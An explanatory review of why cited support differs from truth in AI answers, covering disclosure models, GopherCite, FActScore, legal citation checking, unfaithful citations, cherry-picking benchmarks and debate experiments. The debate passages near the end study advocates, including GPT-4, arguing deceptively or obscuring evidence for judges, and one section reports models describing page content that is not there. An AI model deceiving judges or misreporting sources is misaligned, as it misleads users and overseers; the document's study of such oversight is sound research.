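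In later work on competition, Gentzkow and Kamenica restate one of the conditions: all the information is disclosed if, in every possible state of the world, some party wants that state known. Suppose the apple seller has a rival who also knows the number of apples and wants buyers to think it is low. This time the buyers are naive and believe whatever the evidence they see suggests. If the box holds six apples, the seller will show proof of the sixth to buyers who think it holds five, and the rival will correct buyers who think it holds seven. One of the two always gains by correcting a mistake, so the buyers don't have to interpret silence.

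In the example with 20 documents, suppose an opponent searches the same documents and shows the checker one that goes against the claim. If the claim is true, such a document exists with probability 0.88, which is also the probability that a supporting document exists if the claim is false. So in 88% of cases the checker sees one document on each side, and the claim is 50% likely to be true. In the other 12%, only one side has a document to show, and that side is almost certainly right. If the checker guesses when both sides show a document, it gets about 56% of all claims right.

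A checker who hears no opponent and accepts any claim that comes with a supporting document also gets about 56% right. Hearing an opponent doesn't make a checker more accurate if the checker knows how the prover found the document. But a checker who mistakes that document for a random one will be 90% sure of a claim that is only 53% likely to be true. If each side shows one document, this checker's confidence falls to 50%, which is correct.

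To improve accuracy as well, the checker has to see more of the evidence. If the two sides may show everything they find, the checker sees all 20 documents, typically about 18 on one side and two on the other, and will almost always get the answer right. AI researchers have tested a related arrangement in debate experiments, where two models argue opposite sides before a judge. The arithmetic suggests that success there will depend partly on how much of the evidence the judge has time to read.

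### Evidence from the web, and forged evidence

In Grossman's model, buyers can count the apples in the box. A reader can open a cited page and confirm that it contains the words the answer relies on, but this is like checking what the label on the box says. Full disclosure is enough in the economists' models because the evidence is genuine information about the thing in question. On the web, full disclosure would give the reader all the evidence the prover found, but would not show whether that evidence is reliable.

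Forgery does more damage. The table lists the conditions each result requires, how well evidence from the web meets them, and what happens if provers can forge evidence.

| Result | Main assumption | Evidence from the web | If provers can forge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure (Grossman, Milgrom) | The checker knows what kind of evidence the prover has and can verify it | Readers can open cited pages but can't tell what else the prover found | Every seller writes "100 apples", and buyers stop reading labels |
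| Partial disclosure (Dye) | The prover may have nothing and can't prove it | Fits well, since a search may or may not turn up contrary pages | Sellers who would have kept quiet forge a good label |
| Choice of investigation (Kamenica and Gentzkow) | The checker knows which investigation the prover ran | Readers seldom know every query | The report is always "guilty", so a judge who knows this acquits everyone |
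| Competition (Milgrom and Roberts) | The parties' interests are sufficiently opposed | Holds for some public disputes, but most questions to a chatbot have no opponent | The opponent has to be able to expose forgeries |

As the third row shows, being able to forge evidence can also hurt the prover. The prosecutor gets 60 convictions only because the judge can trust the reports. He would get none if she knew that he could invent results, and 100 if he invented them and she wrongly trusted him.

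Forgery also becomes more tempting when buyers are more suspicious of silence. In the version of Dye's model where half the sellers have counted their apples, a seller with ten apples who says nothing is paid for 41. Where nine in ten have counted, the same seller is paid for only 24, and so gains more by forging a label that reads "100", at least until buyers realize that labels are being forged.

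Asking for more documents works well against selection but does little against forgery. In the example with 20 documents, if one in ten provers with a false claim can forge as many documents as the checker wants, five supporting documents make the claim 88% likely, down from 96%. Forgers can supply any number of documents the checker asks for, so the probability can't rise above 1 / (1 + 0.1), or about 91%.

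Grossman's remedy for goods whose quality buyers can't verify is a warranty. If sellers have no way to prove quality, good and bad products all sell at the same price, which economists call the "lemons" problem. But a manufacturer who can't prove that a car is well built can still promise to pay if it breaks down, and in Grossman's model buyers assume that anyone who offers less than a full warranty is hiding poor quality. The promise works because both sides can see whether the car has broken down. Some claims, such as weather forecasts, can eventually be tested in a similar way, but a claim about what happened at a meeting in 1950 probably never will be.

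### What an opponent can and cannot repair

An opponent is best at finding what the prover left out. If the prover's search returned a contrary page that the answer didn't cite, an opponent who runs the same search has a strong incentive to point to it. The opponent can also run a different search, which helps when the prover's own queries were one-sided. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a defence lawyer who could order a conclusive test would clear the 30 innocent people whom the judge would otherwise convict. The checker only has to look at what the opponent brings, which is much easier than guessing what might be missing.

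However, the opponent can reveal only evidence it can find. If nobody counted the apples, the buyer won't learn how many there are, however long the seller and a rival argue. If both sides rely on the same mistaken timetable, neither will correct it. Evidence can also stay hidden because both sides want it hidden. Two rival apple growers who use the same harmful pesticide will point out each other's half-empty boxes, but neither will mention the pesticide. Gentzkow and Kamenica's condition fails here because no party wants that fact known.

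Whether an opponent can expose a forgery depends largely on what other evidence exists. The opponent can produce the original of an altered public report, or ask the laboratory about a cited experiment that never took place. But if the forged document is the only record of a private conversation, the opponent may know it is false and have only a denial to offer. A dishonest opponent would deny a genuine record in the same words, so the checker learns very little from the denial alone.

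## Experiments that compare support with truth

Researchers can score the same answers for both support and truth to see how often the two scores differ. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, did this in 2022 with GopherCite, an early system that answered questions and quoted web pages as evidence.

### The same answers, scored twice

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, which sent the user's question to Google Search and passed the resulting pages to a language model. The model wrote a short answer and quoted a passage from one of the pages. The software let it quote only text that was on the page. As with WebGPT, a second model trained on human ratings picked the best of many candidate answers. GopherCite did not screen out unreliable pages.

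Human raters judged whether each answer was plausible, meaning a reasonable reply in a conversation, and whether it was supported, meaning that the quotation was enough to convince the rater that the whole answer was true. For example, one GopherCite answer was that strawberries have their seeds on the outside because they are the only fruit that does, and it quoted a page containing the same claim. Raters marked this answer supported but not plausible. They judged 80% of the best version's answers to be both plausible and supported on a set of questions that people had typed into a search engine.

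The team then had people score one set of answers to questions from TruthfulQA in two ways. TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions and had also been used to test WebGPT. First, raters saw each answer with its quotation and judged it as usual. Second, they saw the answer without the quotation, next to correct and incorrect answers from the test set, and judged whether it was literally true of the real world and whether it was informative. For comparison, the team also scored answers from Gopher, the underlying model, which did not search or quote.

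| | Supported and plausible | Truthful and informative | Truthful | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GopherCite | 59.3% | 22.2% | 22.4% | 96.9% |
| Gopher | not scored | 21.2% | 31.0% | 82.2% |

Of GopherCite's answers, 59.3% were supported and plausible and 22.4% were truthful, so at least 36.9% were supported and plausible but false. That is at least 62% of the supported and plausible answers. In the notation of the earlier worked example, *r*, the share of supported claims that are true, was at most about 0.38.

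Searching and quoting also did almost nothing for truth on this test, since Gopher gave nearly as many truthful and informative answers without them. (Gopher's higher score for truthfulness alone comes from answers that were true but told the reader nothing.)

These questions are unusually hard, so *r* should be much higher on ordinary ones. Some of the problem was also specific to GopherCite. WebGPT, which did far better on the same test, could search several times, and its training examples included answers that avoided the question.

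### Slogans and novels as evidence

In two examples, GopherCite gave false answers that raters marked as both supported and plausible. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted a page about the drink's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses that contain controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a description of *Fahrenheit 451*, a novel in which firemen burn such houses.

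The raters were arguably misapplying their instructions, under which they should have marked an answer unsupported if they knew it was false. Their comments suggest that they knew the claims weren't true. Menick and colleagues explain that the examples used to train and check the raters included no cases like these, so the problem hadn't come up. They think that paying more attention to such cases, for instance by searching for them, could narrow the gap.

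Clearer instructions would narrow the gap by lowering the score for support, but they would not make any more answers true. The deeper problem, according to Menick and colleagues, is that hardly anyone publishes a page stating that Red Bull does not make people grow wings. A system that must quote something can easily find the slogan but has nothing to quote for the true answer. GopherCite did better when asked what percentage of the brain people use, because writers have often debunked the myth that it is only 10%. It answered "all of it" and quoted one of those writers.

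Other true claims are hard to support with a short quotation because the evidence is spread over many documents. To show that no US president was ever an AI researcher, a system would have to list the occupations of every president.

### Measures of "factuality"

GopherCite's developers could compare support with truth because TruthfulQA came with answers that other people had already judged true or false. Most measures of factuality lack such independent judgments and count a claim as correct if a chosen source supports it.

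*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) is a test set built from Wikipedia. Annotators wrote claims based on Wikipedia sentences and then altered many of them, for instance by negating a claim or swapping one person for another. Annotators then labelled each claim by asking whether the selected Wikipedia sentences alone would give them strong reason to believe or disbelieve it. One claim was "Shakira is Canadian". A sentence describing her as a Colombian singer doesn't settle this, because she could have had two nationalities and the annotators were supposed to leave out their own knowledge. The recommended label was therefore "not enough info", although the claim is false.

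FEVER at least requires a program to find the right evidence. Thorne and colleagues' first program correctly labelled 50.9% of claims, but only 31.9% when they also required correct evidence for each "supported" or "refuted" label. More than a third of its correct labels therefore lacked the evidence to justify them.

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, openly define truth in terms of a source. They argue that the truthfulness of a statement should depend on a source that users consider trustworthy, and they chose Wikipedia. Their procedure for scoring a language model has four steps:

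1. Give the model the prompt "Tell me a bio of" followed by a name. The researchers used 183 people, from the very famous to the very obscure, all of whom had Wikipedia pages. They set aside any reply in which the model declined to answer.
2. Split the biography into atomic facts, which are short statements that each contain one piece of information. A language model drafted the list and a person corrected it. ChatGPT's biographies contained about 35 facts on average.
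3. Compare each fact with Wikipedia. Freelancers with experience of fact-checking labelled it supported, not supported or irrelevant. In a biography of the singer Ylona Garcia, the fact that she appeared in the show *ASAP* was supported, and the fact that she appeared in *Maalaala Mo Kaya* was not. That *Maalaala Mo Kaya* is a TV show then counted as irrelevant.
4. Divide the number of supported facts by the number of all facts, including irrelevant ones, and average the result over the biographies.

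ChatGPT scored 58.3% and Perplexity, which could search the web, scored 71.5%. Two people labelled the same facts in a tenth of the data and agreed on 88% to 96% of them, depending on which model wrote the biography.

Human evaluation cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also automated it. Their program splits the text into individual facts. For each one, it retrieves five passages from the person's Wikipedia page and gives them to a language model along with the fact and the words "True or False?". For ChatGPT's biographies, the best version estimated a score of 58.7%, almost the same as the human result.

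An average can be accurate even when many of the individual verdicts are wrong. If 58 of 100 facts are supported, a program that wrongly accepts ten facts and wrongly rejects ten others will still report 58%. Min and colleagues found a similar mismatch between average scores and individual verdicts. When they used ChatGPT as the checker, it was better at judging individual facts, but it mostly erred by accepting unsupported ones, so it estimated a score of 65.1%. A program whose errors cancel out can be good enough for comparing models and still be a poor guide to whether a particular sentence has support.

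SAFE, a measure introduced in 2024, also splits a long answer into facts but checks them against Google results. According to *HalluLens* (2025), SAFE's developers chose a search engine partly because its results stay up to date. The choice of source may not matter much for some topics. *FactAlign* (2024) replaced Google with Wikipedia and compared the counts from the two versions, which had a correlation of 0.93 for supported facts and 0.82 for unsupported ones. But two methods can produce similar counts while disagreeing about which facts have support, and even agreement on individual facts wouldn't show that either source was right.

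*Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) points out that measures of this kind typically treat all retrieved sources as equally reliable. A partial exception is *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), which describes a method for training models to make fewer false statements. To prepare the data, a language model judges whether Google results support a claim. It is told to consider whether each link is trustworthy and to answer "inconclusive" if the results conflict.

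The same caution applies to Amani and colleagues' finding, reported earlier, that claims in ChatGPT's answers scored higher for factuality when the cited page supported them. They got those scores from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, with web search turned on, so to some extent they were comparing support from the cited pages with support from the pages found by the search.

### When support is a good estimate of truth

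The defence of these measures is that the difference between support and truth doesn't matter when the source is good enough. If Wikipedia is nearly always right about people's lives and leaves little out, nearly all supported claims will be true and nearly all unsupported ones will be false.

Min and colleagues searched the rest of the web for 30 claims about obscure people that Wikipedia didn't support. They found support for three, including the title of a memoir by the campaigner Hibo Wardere. If one in ten of all ChatGPT's unsupported claims were true, its score would rise from 58.3% to about 62.5%. This correction is small even though the sample came from the people Wikipedia covers least well.

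This check measures how many unsupported facts are true but not how many supported facts are false, so it tests only half of the defence. Wikipedia contains some errors. Perplexity wrote that the producer Sajid Nadiadwala had won various awards for a debut director for the film *Kick*. One passage in Wikipedia supported this claim, but a table there listed only one award, and the news article cited for the passage didn't back it up. In another case, annotators disagreed about whether Gerhard Fischer was an inventor. The title of his Wikipedia page identifies him as one because of the metal detector, but Alexander Graham Bell had made such a device decades earlier.

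Min and colleagues chose biographies because they mostly consist of specific, undisputed facts. They don't recommend the measure for debatable claims or for sources that often conflict. Even for a biography, a high score doesn't mean the text is complete. One example text about Mary I of England says she was excluded from the line of succession but doesn't explain how she got back into it and became queen.

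Legal claims are harder to check because a court decision may support a statement of law that a later court has rejected. *CaseFacts* (2026) describes a set of 6,294 legal claims labeled "supported", "refuted" or "overruled", so a checker has to find out whether a precedent still stands. Models were less accurate when they could search the whole web than when they had no search, because they retrieved decisions that carried little authority.

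The open web is also a weak basis for the defence. In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026), experts reviewed 187 answers based on web searches and flagged at least one source as untrustworthy or irrelevant in 35% of them. They flagged about 10% of the individual web sources. Only 6% of answers drawn from a curated collection had a flagged source, but the comparison isn't fair because the experts checked only whether the curated articles were up to date.

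So the defence works well for single, settled facts that a well-maintained reference work covers. It is much weaker for SAFE or a chatbot that searches the web, unless another step judges the sources.

### How well checkers judge support

Even when the source is good, the checker has to read it correctly. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, tested this with citations from US court opinions and legal briefs. A lawyer who cites a case usually gives the page that supports the point, and other lawyers expect to find the support there. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), another test of legal checkers, counts an accurate quotation as a false citation if the page number is wrong.

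Verma took real citations, assumed that they were correct, and altered some of them. In the easiest version of the test, the altered citation pointed to an unrelated case, and in the hardest, to the wrong page of the right case. The checker received the paragraph making the legal point and the text of the cited page, and decided whether the page supported the point. Verma tried 14 configurations of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as the checker.

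They caught 93% to 100% of the unrelated cases. When only the page was wrong, they caught 37% to 61% in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. The models that caught the most also tended to reject more valid citations. Verma then tried a stricter prompt, with instructions to look for quoted words on the page and not to accept a page merely for being on the right topic. The table gives results for four configurations on court opinions:

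| | Wrong pages caught | Valid citations rejected | Wrong pages caught, strict prompt | Valid citations rejected, strict prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61% | 35% | 78% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 60% | 13% | 73% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% | 11% | 68% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37% | 4% | 52% | 5% |

Suppose ten of 100 citations give the wrong page. GPT-5.4 with the ordinary prompt would catch six of them and wrongly reject about 12 of the 90 valid ones. Of the citations it accepted, 95% would be valid, up from 90% before the check. The strict prompt would raise this to about 96% but reject about 18 valid citations. A lawyer might be happy to recheck the rejected citations by hand, but a program that deleted them all would remove far more valid citations than invalid ones.

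GPT-5's explanations for accepting a wrong page can look convincing, but about two thirds of them described content that was not on the page. For example, one opinion quoted a decision about Donald Trump's casinos to support the principle that courts must read statements in context. Verma changed the page number in the citation, and the new page discussed competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the altered citation and wrote that the page "explicitly says" something about context that was not there.

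Verma's explanation is that models treat a page on the right topic as if it supported the point. Only the page numbers were wrong, so the models may also have passed some statements because they recognised them as correct law. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same models nearly always rejected correct statements when the cited case was unrelated.

The catch rates may be slightly too low. Legal analysts reviewed a small sample and agreed with the intended labels 84% to 88% of the time, so a few of the "wrong" pages probably did support the point. The newest models in the study date from early 2026, and later ones may do better.

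Automated checkers also make mistakes with numbers. When Aarnes and Setty (2025) altered the numbers in fact-checking examples in *NumPert*, the accuracy of even leading commercial models fell by up to 62%. Other mistakes happen because the checker isn't given the right passage. Min and colleagues examined 30 mistakes by their automated checker and traced 70% to retrieved passages with no direct evidence about the fact, and only 3% to misreading the right passage.

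### Do the best models at one do best at the other?

If support and accuracy called on the same skill, the models that stick most closely to a document would also give the most accurate answers. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, provide scores for checking this. They ran 15 models on several benchmarks, including these three:

- Grounding: the model writes a long answer based on a document it has been given, and other models judge whether the document supports the answer.
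- Parametric: the model answers short factual questions from memory. One question, quoted in Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025), is who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*.
- Search: the model answers harder questions with a web search tool, which is the same for every model.

The table gives accuracy in percent for six of the models, with each model's rank among the 15.

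| | Grounding | Parametric | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 (1st) | 63.2 (2nd) | 63.9 (13th) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 (2nd) | 30.7 (9th) | 60.0 (15th) |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 (3rd) | 55.8 (5th) | 77.7 (2nd) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 (4th) | 76.4 (1st) | 83.8 (1st) |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1 (5th) | 30.6 (10th) | 73.2 (6th) |
| o3 | 36.2 (14th) | 57.1 (4th) | 74.8 (4th) |

Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked second at keeping to a document (grounding) and last at answering questions by searching. OpenAI's o3 had nearly the opposite ranking. Gemini 3 Pro was much more accurate than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on both kinds of question, but its grounding score was five points lower.

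Across all 15 models, the rank correlation is 0.28 between Grounding and Parametric and 0.04 between Grounding and Search, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. However, Parametric and Search, the two tests of accuracy, also correlate only weakly with each other, at 0.23. Remembering a fact, finding it on the web and keeping to a document seem to be largely separate skills, so the low correlations with Grounding don't come only from the difference between support and truth. A knowledgeable model might do badly on Grounding by adding true facts that aren't in the document.

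The top rankings have since changed, but different models still led different tests. In March 2026, according to the newsletter The Aggregate Digest, GPT-5.2 was first on Grounding with 76%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was first on Search with 86% and on Parametric with 79%.

This comparison is looser than GopherCite's because each benchmark uses different questions. The Parametric benchmark also depends on a source, since Cheng and colleagues kept only questions whose answers Wikipedia explicitly supports. Support from Wikipedia is probably close enough to truth for questions such as who played the harmonica on a record.

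### Citations the model did not rely on

A citation can also mislead readers about where an answer came from. Suppose a chatbot uses what it learned in training to write that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then attaches a page that supports the claim. The claim is true and supported, but the chatbot didn't use the page to produce it.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) defines a citation as faithful if the model retrieved the cited document, the document supports the claim, and the document causally influenced the claim. A test of support covers only the second condition.

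It is hard to see which documents influenced a model, so the researchers tested whether one would cite a passage they had altered. They used Command-R+, which Cohere trained to answer from documents and cite them, and gave it five Wikipedia passages with each question. In one example, it answered that Carl Weathers played Apollo Creed in the *Rocky* films and cited two passages. The researchers then added only the words "Carl Weathers" to the end of an unrelated passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, included it with the others and asked again. Command-R+ gave the same answer but now also cited the Nixon passage, which contained no information about who played Apollo Creed.

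They repeated this with three kinds of passage and counted only the cases in which the same words turned up again in the new answer:

- Unrelated passages: the model cited 116 of 936 (12%).
- Passages it had earlier judged relevant but not cited: 273 of 476 (57%).
- Passages it had earlier cited for a different statement: 290 of 525 (55%).

Wallat and colleagues summarise this as up to 57% of citations being unfaithful. However, that figure is the share of one kind of doctored passage that one model cited, and the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful could be much lower. Most of the doctored passages also didn't support the claim, so the experiment mainly shows that Command-R+ will cite a passage because it contains the right words. The researchers take this as a sign that the model often generates an answer first and then finds matching text to cite.

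An unfaithful citation can still be good evidence. An encyclopedia entry that gives Berlin as Germany's capital supports that claim however the model arrived at it. But a model that looks for a page to match its answer is like the prover with 20 documents, which can usually find one that supports a false claim. Systems that write first and search for sources afterwards are designed to work this way. Wallat and colleagues suggest that a model answering from memory should either leave out the citation or list "model memory" as the source, so readers know they still have to find a document themselves.

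## Experiments with true but selected evidence

A text can mislead even if its source supports every statement in it. The writer may have put the statements in a misleading order or left out one that would have changed the reader's mind. A checker that tests one statement at a time has trouble detecting either problem, and several experiments have measured this difficulty.

### True statements in a false order

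In an example from *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025), the true account is that Mike is violent, he and Amy break up, and Amy later goes out with John. If the outing comes first, the same events suggest that Amy provoked the violence.

The researchers built a set of 1,303 test cases, called MontageLie, around this trick. Each case starts with a long text, either the script of a television episode or a work of literature, and an accurate summary of it. They then produced false versions of the summary in three steps:

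1. GPT-4o-mini split the summary into a list of events in the order they happened.
2. A program shuffled the list by a chosen amount, measured as the share of pairs of events that end up in the wrong order. Ten events make 45 pairs. The version that should be easiest to detect would reverse 36 to 40 of them, and the hardest only three to six.
3. GPT-4o-mini wrote a new summary from the shuffled list, adding one event at a time. Its instructions were that each new event came after everything already in the text.

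Two people checked 200 of the false summaries. They found that almost all of them kept the original events but changed the meaning.

A checker reads the source and scores each summary on how well the source supports it. The table shows roughly how often each method would score an accurate summary above a false one, so guessing would get 50%.

| Method | What it checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore, using GPT-4o-mini | Each short fact | 50.5% |
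| SummaC-Conv | Each sentence | 55.9% |
| AlignScore | Each sentence | 56.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | The whole summary at once | 63.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | The whole summary at once | 64.2% |
| DoveScore, using GPT-4o-mini | Each short fact, and the order of events | 65.3% |

FActScore did no better than chance at telling the false summary from the accurate one, because both contain the same facts and every fact passes. The same model did better when it read the whole summary, because splitting a text into facts loses their order.

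DoveScore is the repair that Zheng and colleagues propose. It separates events from descriptions that don't depend on time, such as the fact that octopuses have three hearts. After checking each fact against the source, it has a model arrange the supported events twice, once in the order the source gives and once in the order the summary gives. The score is

*α*·*E*·*O* + (1 − *α*)·*D*

where *α* is the share of facts that are events, *E* and *D* are the shares of events and descriptions that the source supports, and *O* is the share of event pairs that come in the same order in both texts. Suppose a summary contains eight events and two descriptions, all supported, but half of the event pairs are the wrong way round. Checking each fact separately gives a perfect score of 1, while DoveScore gives 0.8 × 1 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6.

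This is a large improvement on FActScore but only about one point better than giving the same model the whole summary. On the hardest summaries, DoveScore got 57.9%, slightly less than the 59.2% Qwen3-32B got when given the whole summary. Zheng and colleagues think the sorting step needs the most work. Current models may do considerably better, because the ones tested were small or are now well over a year old.

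MontageLie shows checkers failing at the task they are meant to do, which is to judge whether a source supports a summary. The source contradicts the order of events in the false summary, so a careful reader with both texts could see that it doesn't support the summary as a whole. The task is harder when the text given to the checker leaves out the fact that would change the verdict.

### Cherry-picking as a verdict

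The usual labels, "supported", "refuted" and "not enough info", don't suit a claim that is accurate but misleading. *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) therefore added a fourth, "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking", for claims on which sources disagree and claims that are technically true but leave out important context. Its dataset contains 4,568 real claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had investigated.

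The evidence for each claim is a set of questions and answers. Akhtar, Aly and colleagues (2025), in *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, show how this works for a claim from November 2020 by the speaker Morgan Griffith, that the United States had succeeded in reducing greenhouse emissions in previous years:

- What were total US greenhouse gas emissions in 2007? They were 7,371 million metric tons.
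- When did they drop? In 2017 they were 6,472.3 million metric tons.
- Did they rise after 2017? Yes. Carbon dioxide emissions went up by an estimated 3.4% in 2018.

The first two answers support the claim, so a checker that stopped there would accept it. The third answer is why the claim is labelled cherry-picking. Asking the right questions is therefore a large part of the task, and the people who built the dataset could use the professional fact-check to help them do it.

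One annotator wrote the questions, answered them from web pages published before the claim, and chose a verdict. A second annotator saw only the claim, the questions and the answers, and chose a verdict. If the two disagreed, new annotators repeated both steps. If they disagreed too, the researchers discarded the claim. This makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it may have removed some subtler cases of cherry-picking.

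AVeriTeC is the basis of a competition, or "shared task", in which programs find evidence about a claim and then choose a verdict. A correct verdict counts only if the program's evidence matches enough of the annotators' evidence. The table gives the overall winner's score on claims with each label, where 1 is perfect. The 2025 competition was the latest on written claims, and the 2026 one used claims that combine text and images.

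| Winner | Supported | Refuted | Not enough evidence | Conflicting/cherry-picking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, TUDA_MAI | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| 2025, CTU AIC | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 2026, HUMANE | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.29 |

No other program did much better on the last label. The best score in 2024 was 0.21, according to *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (2024). In 2026, every program except the winner scored zero, according to *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026).

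The label is rare, so these scores are based on very few claims. In 2025 it applied to 17 of the 1,000 claims, and the winner got one right. In 2026 it applied to seven of 352, and the winner got two right. The scores also aren't comparable between years. In 2025, for example, programs had to run on a single graphics processor and average no more than a minute per claim, and the organisers had changed how they scored evidence.

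One might suspect that the programs simply failed to find the contrary evidence. That is part of the problem, but in 2025 the organisers also had people read a sample of what the programs found and choose a verdict from it. When these readers chose "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking", the program had chosen "refuted" 65% of the time, "supported" 24% of the time and the same label as the reader only 6% of the time. The programs had often found evidence on both sides and then picked one. (For someone deciding whether to trust a cherry-picked claim, "refuted" is at least a safer mistake than "supported".)

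The competition also gives teams little reason to work on the problem. In 2024, a team called Papelo stopped its program from using the two rarer labels because its language model chose them too often. A program that never used the cherry-picking label in 2025 would have lost at most 1.7% of the available score.

### Looking for what a claim leaves out

A program can also look for omissions directly. *The Missing Parts* (Tang, Wang and Tung, 2025) describes one called TRACER, which reconsiders another checker's verdict on a claim. In one example, the first checker labelled the claim "Under the Obama economy, utility bills are higher" true because bills had gone up.

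TRACER first separated the evidence the claim reflected from the evidence it left out. It then inferred the claim's implied message, that Obama's policies were to blame. Next, it listed assumptions the message depends on and checked whether the message would still hold if each one were false. Finally, it searched the omitted evidence for sentences relevant to the important assumptions. It found one stating that rates had risen much faster under Bush and changed the verdict to "half-true".

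Bills were higher, so the claim is still true. The omitted sentence weakens a conclusion that the claim suggests to listeners but doesn't state. An ordinary test of support doesn't cover that conclusion.

Adding TRACER to an existing checker raised the share of half-true claims it caught from 38% to 67% in a test on 2,000 claims from PolitiFact. Of the claims the checker called half-true, 55% had that rating, compared with 54% before, so the gain didn't come from applying the label more carelessly. F1, which combines these two shares on a scale up to 100, rose from 44.4 to 60.5.

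However, TRACER got its evidence from PolitiFact's own article about each claim, with the ruling removed. A journalist had already worked out what was missing and written it down. The experiment shows that a program can recognise an important omission when it is given the missing fact, which is easier than finding the fact. The earlier paper *Beware of deception* (Singamsetty, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) suggests how much such help matters. Its classifier, which sorted claims into true, half-true and false, had an average F1 of 72 when it read PolitiFact's justification and 82 when it read only the one or two most relevant sentences.

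A follow-up, *Debating the Unspoken* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tests a program that has to find the evidence itself. The program, RADAR, retrieves 20 passages from a collection of 41,952 documents and gives them to a language model playing three roles. A "Politician" makes the best case for the claim, a "Scientist" looks for missing or selectively presented context, and a "Judge" reads their exchange and decides. RADAR's F1 on half-true claims was 56.5, compared with 41.5 for a version in which the roles didn't interact. When both versions were given the full evidence for each claim, they scored 61.1 and 51.1, so the exchange helped more when the evidence was incomplete.

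The version without the exchange was a weak baseline, though. With retrieved evidence, it labelled only 58% of all claims correctly, compared with 78% for RADAR and 75% for calling every claim false. RADAR's F1 on AVeriTeC's cherry-picking label was only 24. The Politician and the Scientist also read the same 20 passages, so if the search misses a fact, the Scientist can flag a possible gap but can't fill it.

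### One advocate or two

In another group of experiments, the advocates have all the evidence while the judge has almost none. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) gave human judges a hard question about a science-fiction story and two possible answers, one of them correct. The judges couldn't read the story, and general knowledge didn't help because the events were invented. Most judges began close to 50:50 between the two answers.

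Two advocates who could read the whole story argued for opposite answers. In each turn, an advocate could write 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotations. The software highlighted quotations that matched the story word for word, so the judge knew they were genuine. One round of debate revealed at most about 1.8% of an average story. The judge chose when to stop and lost points for every extra round.

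For comparison, judges also questioned advocates who worked alone. The single advocate had to defend the correct answer in half the cases and the incorrect one in the rest. This advocate could write and quote twice as much per turn. The 19 participants were mostly students from New York University's debate team, and they took turns as judges and advocates. GPT-4 replaced the human advocates in some sessions.

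| Advocates | Judge's accuracy with one advocate | Judge's accuracy with two opposed advocates |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 | 80% | 78% |

When the advocates were human, adding a second one reduced the judges' errors from 26% to 16%. The debates were also about a third shorter than the sessions with one advocate and used 61% as much quoted text. In the earlier example with 20 documents, an opponent who could show one document didn't improve accuracy, because every document carried the same weight. But a single passage in a story can be enough to answer a question, and an opponent who has read the story knows where to find it.

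With one human advocate, 52% of the judges' errors happened because the advocate obscured the relevant evidence. With two, 46% happened because the advocate for the correct answer missed an important argument or passage. More skilful advocates should be better at hiding evidence when they are alone, and less likely to miss it when they have an opponent. Michael and colleagues therefore expected debate to become more useful as AI systems got better at arguing. They suggest that debate showed no benefit with GPT-4 because in 2023 the model was not yet good enough at either deceiving or arguing.

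Later experiments partly bear this out:

- *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an experiment from 2024 that used language models of different strengths as advocates. Judges agreed more often with a stronger model when it argued alone, and their accuracy fell.
- *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) used language models as both advocates and judges, with the judges weaker than the advocates. Stronger debaters made the judges more accurate, though the effect was smaller than in previous studies.

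The second of these experiments also extended the comparison from reading questions to mathematics, coding, logic and images. On every task, judges were more accurate with two advocates than with a single advocate whose side was randomly assigned. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that two advocates also led to greater accuracy in Michael and colleagues' experiment and in another by Khan and colleagues (2024), although in Michael and colleagues' experiment this was true only of human advocates.

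These comparisons put the single advocate at a disadvantage, because it has to defend the wrong answer half of the time. If a chatbot is right 90% of the time, a user who believes everything it writes will also be right 90% of the time. The results therefore show more about what happens when an advocate is wrong than about the average value of a second opinion. When *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* let the advocates choose their own side, wrong answers still convinced judges less often in debates than with a single advocate.

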